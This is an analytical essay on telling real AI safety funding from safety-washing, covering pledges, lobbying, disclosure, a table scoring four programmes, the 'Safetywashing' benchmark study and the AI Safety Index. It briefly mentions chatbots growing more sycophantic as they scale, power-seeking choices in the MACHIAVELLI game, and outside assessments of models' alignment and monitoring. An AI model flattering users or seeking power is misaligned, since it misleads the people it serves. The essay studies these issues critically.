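*Payment against pledge* compares what a funder has paid with what it should have paid by now. This requires a pledge with a date, and leaving out the date is the easiest way for a funder to avoid breaking its pledge. Breaking a pledge, as BP and Shell did when they dropped their climate targets, is strong evidence against a funder, but keeping one is weaker evidence in its favour. A company can keep its pledge while hoping to influence the rules, as British gambling companies did when they gave more than they had promised.

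The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $1 billion within a year of spring 2026 and $25 billion with no deadline. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on a *New York Times* article, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. That puts the first pledge on schedule, but there is no way to tell whether the second is late.

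The OpenAI Foundation's new tax filing values its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The earlier estimate of $130 billion was too low. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of the year-end total, though it received its present stake only in October. The $1 billion it has since approved is 0.6% of that total.

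*Cash spent on safety relative to revenue or political spending* over the same period is a weak sign. The best historical support for it is Philip Morris, which in 2003 spent 65 times as much on promotions as on preventing youth smoking. But some excellent safety work is cheap, and a company can inflate the ratio by counting credits at full price or counting several years of grants as one year's. It can also count ordinary philanthropy as safety spending, and such philanthropy made up most of what the OpenAI Foundation had announced by October.

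### What the company does at the same time

*Lobbying that matches the message* is a strong sign because a company that asks for a strict rule may have to follow it. Outsiders can check for this by comparing a company's positions on bills with its speeches. The tobacco industry failed this test when it used its shopkeeper programme to help pass weak state laws that stopped towns from making stricter ones.

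Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, made a similar comparison, noting that OpenAI opposed California's AI transparency law, SB 53, and backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. Companies can hide a mismatch by leaving the opposition to a trade association or an executive's super PAC. They can also support a strict bill that has no chance of passing.

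*Addressing the funder's own hazards* is a moderate sign that the funding is real. Its strength depends on how much of the money goes to reducing harm from the funder's own product, and on whether the funder also changes that product. British American Tobacco supported work on hepatitis partly to draw attention away from smoking. More subtly, a funder can address the right problem but fix only a small part of it. The oil companies' methane cuts are real, but burning the fuel they sell causes about 95% of the emissions.

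*Full disclosure* is only weak evidence that funding is real, but its absence is strong evidence of safety-washing. The test is whether a stranger can find the funder, the amount and the terms in the recipient's own publications. Meta and Drinkaware's funders pass at least the first part, as do most firms that want credit, and companies can also disclose on a page that nobody reads. A company that hides its role, as OpenAI did with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, probably wants something that openness would undermine.

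The OpenAI Foundation discloses some programmes better than others. In October it named all 163 recipients of its community grants, but its home page still listed Zaremba's essay, which names no recipients, as the latest news on AI resilience. The Foundation had announced about $415 million by then, so either it approved a lot more in the autumn or it had not yet named the recipients of much of the $1 billion.

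*Messages that match those of independent bodies* are a moderate sign that an industry-funded body is doing real safety work. Researchers can list what an independent agency tells the public and check what the funded body leaves out. Of 26 alcohol industry bodies, 24 left out or misrepresented evidence on cancer. A funded body can still pass this check by including every fact but making the unfavourable ones hard to find. The sign is harder to use for AI, because independent experts disagree about the largest risks and AI has no equivalent of the official drinking guidelines.

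*Timing around scandals and bills* is a weak sign. The measure is how close a gift came to a scandal or a vote, compared with the funder's usual pattern of giving. The best evidence for it is the link between foundation grants and committee seats, but finding that link took data on hundreds of companies. A single gift often has an innocent explanation, as OpenAI's cyberdefence promise after the Hugging Face breach did. A company can also avoid looking opportunistic by preparing a programme and waiting for a quiet month to announce it.

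Companies can time voluntary promises to come before rules as well as after scandals. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes commitments that AI companies made in 2023 and said they would follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. That promise is equally consistent with hoping the regulations would never come and with wanting something in place until they did.

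### Independent evaluation of results

*Independent evaluation* is a strong sign, and the only one that bears directly on whether the money worked. Someone with no stake in the result compares the people or systems a programme reached with similar ones it didn't, and publishes the findings. The Tobacco Institute instead asked lobbyists to rate its youth programmes as legislative tools. A funder can imitate evaluation by reporting how many people it reached, or by choosing and paying a friendly evaluator.

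In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessments could become very good evidence about OpenAI's own safety work, but the field has few specialists and their funding overlaps. Apollo Research, for example, has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI helped to finance.

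### Four AI programmes

"Unclear" in the table means that the sources behind these entries leave the question open, and the funder may have answered it elsewhere.

| Sign and strength | OpenAI Foundation | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project (OpenAI's share) | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that could embarrass the funder (strong) | Unclear; the SecureBio grant excludes model testing | Yes | Possibly | Little; mostly flaws in others' software |
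| Control given up (strong) | No; the Foundation's board overlaps with OpenAI's | Partly until 2025, less since | Yes, to a government institute | No |
| Renewal beyond the funder's discretion (moderate) | No | No; the Forum is spending what remains | No, but other donors supply most of the money | No |
| Payment against pledge (strong if broken) | On schedule for $1 billion; no date for $25 billion | Over $5 million awarded in the latest round, of over $10 million | Unclear | Gave the promised access |
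| Size (weak) | Approved 0.6% of its stake | Tiny beside its funders' revenue | 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Unclear; the cost is partly lost sales |
| Lobbying matches (strong) | Mixed | Varies by company | Mixed | Mostly |
| Own hazards (moderate) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic held back the product |
| Disclosure (strong if absent) | Partial | Names donors and recipients, but not each donor's share | Good on amount and terms | Unclear |
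| Messages match (moderate) | Partly; the resilience essay is silent on holding back models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Timing (weak) | No clear link to a scandal | Began three months after the first White House commitments | Unclear | Came with the model that created the need |
| Independent evaluation (strong) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Counting the good signs would be a mistake because they differ in strength and several overlap. The Alignment Project looks best on control because OpenAI gave up the choice of recipients, but OpenAI contributed only $7.5 million, while a board that overlaps heavily with its own decides on the Foundation's $1 billion. That is roughly what one would expect from a company that likes independent research but doesn't want to spend much on it.

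The AI Safety Fund's choice of projects is better than its governance. One grant pays Nemesys Insights to study *human uplift*, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something dangerous. No company had run such a trial on the flagship models that the Index assessed, according to the Index, so the companies were helping to pay for a kind of test they hadn't done themselves.

The strongest sign that Glasswing is real defence funding is that Anthropic kept a finished model off the market. Anthropic also chose the defenders who got it, so an outside count of the flaws they fixed before attackers could exploit them would be better evidence than any of the current signs.

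### Safety scores that measure capability

Even an independent evaluator needs a way to measure safety. For AI models this is often a *benchmark*, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. If the score rises whenever a company builds a larger model, the company can present ordinary product development as safety work.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested how often capability gains could be presented as safety progress. They combined the scores of dozens of language models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score per model. For the 26 chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the ability test results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation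 of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The researchers treated any correlation below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Correlation with capability |
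|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to users who try to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in a game | −49.9% |
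| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A company could improve its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, even as its chatbot became more likely to flatter people.

Whether a measure tracks safety or general capability can depend on its formula. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives them 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) and 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4), so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration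 error alone.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways that safetywashing arises: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies report flattering scores when the public or regulators press them, and researchers describe ordinary work as safety work to win grants. A benchmark's creators can't prevent this by explaining how to use the benchmark. The bias test BBQ, for example, includes questions with a clear answer as a check on the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

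A benchmark that tracks capability can still measure something important. A model that states fewer falsehoods is safer in one respect. The study's argument is that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety money does more good elsewhere. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability. A correlated benchmark can still test a technique fairly if researchers compare the same model before and after applying it, though the study found that researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

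Later work mostly supports the main worry and complicates the details.

- *Honesty.* Several of the same researchers built a test that separates lying from being wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.
- *Agents.* Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked tests for AI agents. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Three agent-safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders.
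- *More benchmarks.* Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other tests with the same label, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. BBQ's accuracy score behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test, and it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

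Desai and colleagues found the same patterns in models released before and after October 2024, so the problem isn't limited to the older models of the first study. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about small samples, including the first study's 26 chat models. Two safety scores seemed to trade off among their first seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the relation disappeared when the sample grew to 18. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings in how they connect test scores to real risk.

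A funder that claims progress on safety should separate the effect of its research from gains that come from a more capable model. Suppose a company pays for honesty research and its new model scores 80 on a truthfulness test, up from 60. If an equally capable model from a company that did no such research scores 78, the research accounts for about two of the 20 points.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

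The AI Safety Index grades companies on more than benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, publishes it twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

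Anthropic scored highest in the Index with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. (The Index lists OpenAI's grade as both C and C+, but C is correct because a C+ starts at 2.3.) xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for preparing against extreme risks from future AI.

The Index is most useful for judging two of the signs above, whether conduct matches the message and whether evaluation is independent. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds. They also noted that payment from the developer limited the independence of outside testing at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that outsiders finished testing an OpenAI model only after staff were already using it widely.

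Only one indicator covers support for outside safety research, and it combines funding with mentoring and access to models. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each area equally, which they need not do, this one would determine about 4% of a company's overall grade. No indicator measures whether the outside work a company funded reduced any risk.

The Index has other gaps, some of which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The institute can't verify what companies say or see how well they protect their models from theft. Four of the nine indicators for current harms are collections of benchmarks, so some of the grade may reward capability. One collection, from the Center for AI Safety, covers calibration, honesty under pressure and resistance to misuse. These are closer to the kinds of test on which the center's own researchers found it hard to raise scores just by building a larger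 model.

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, isn't neutral either. Its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement that the Institute lists among its own projects. The statement calls for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could have good reasons to reject the statement and still run a careful laboratory.

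The summer grades use evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's cyberdefence programme, the SecureBio grant and the embedded assessments.
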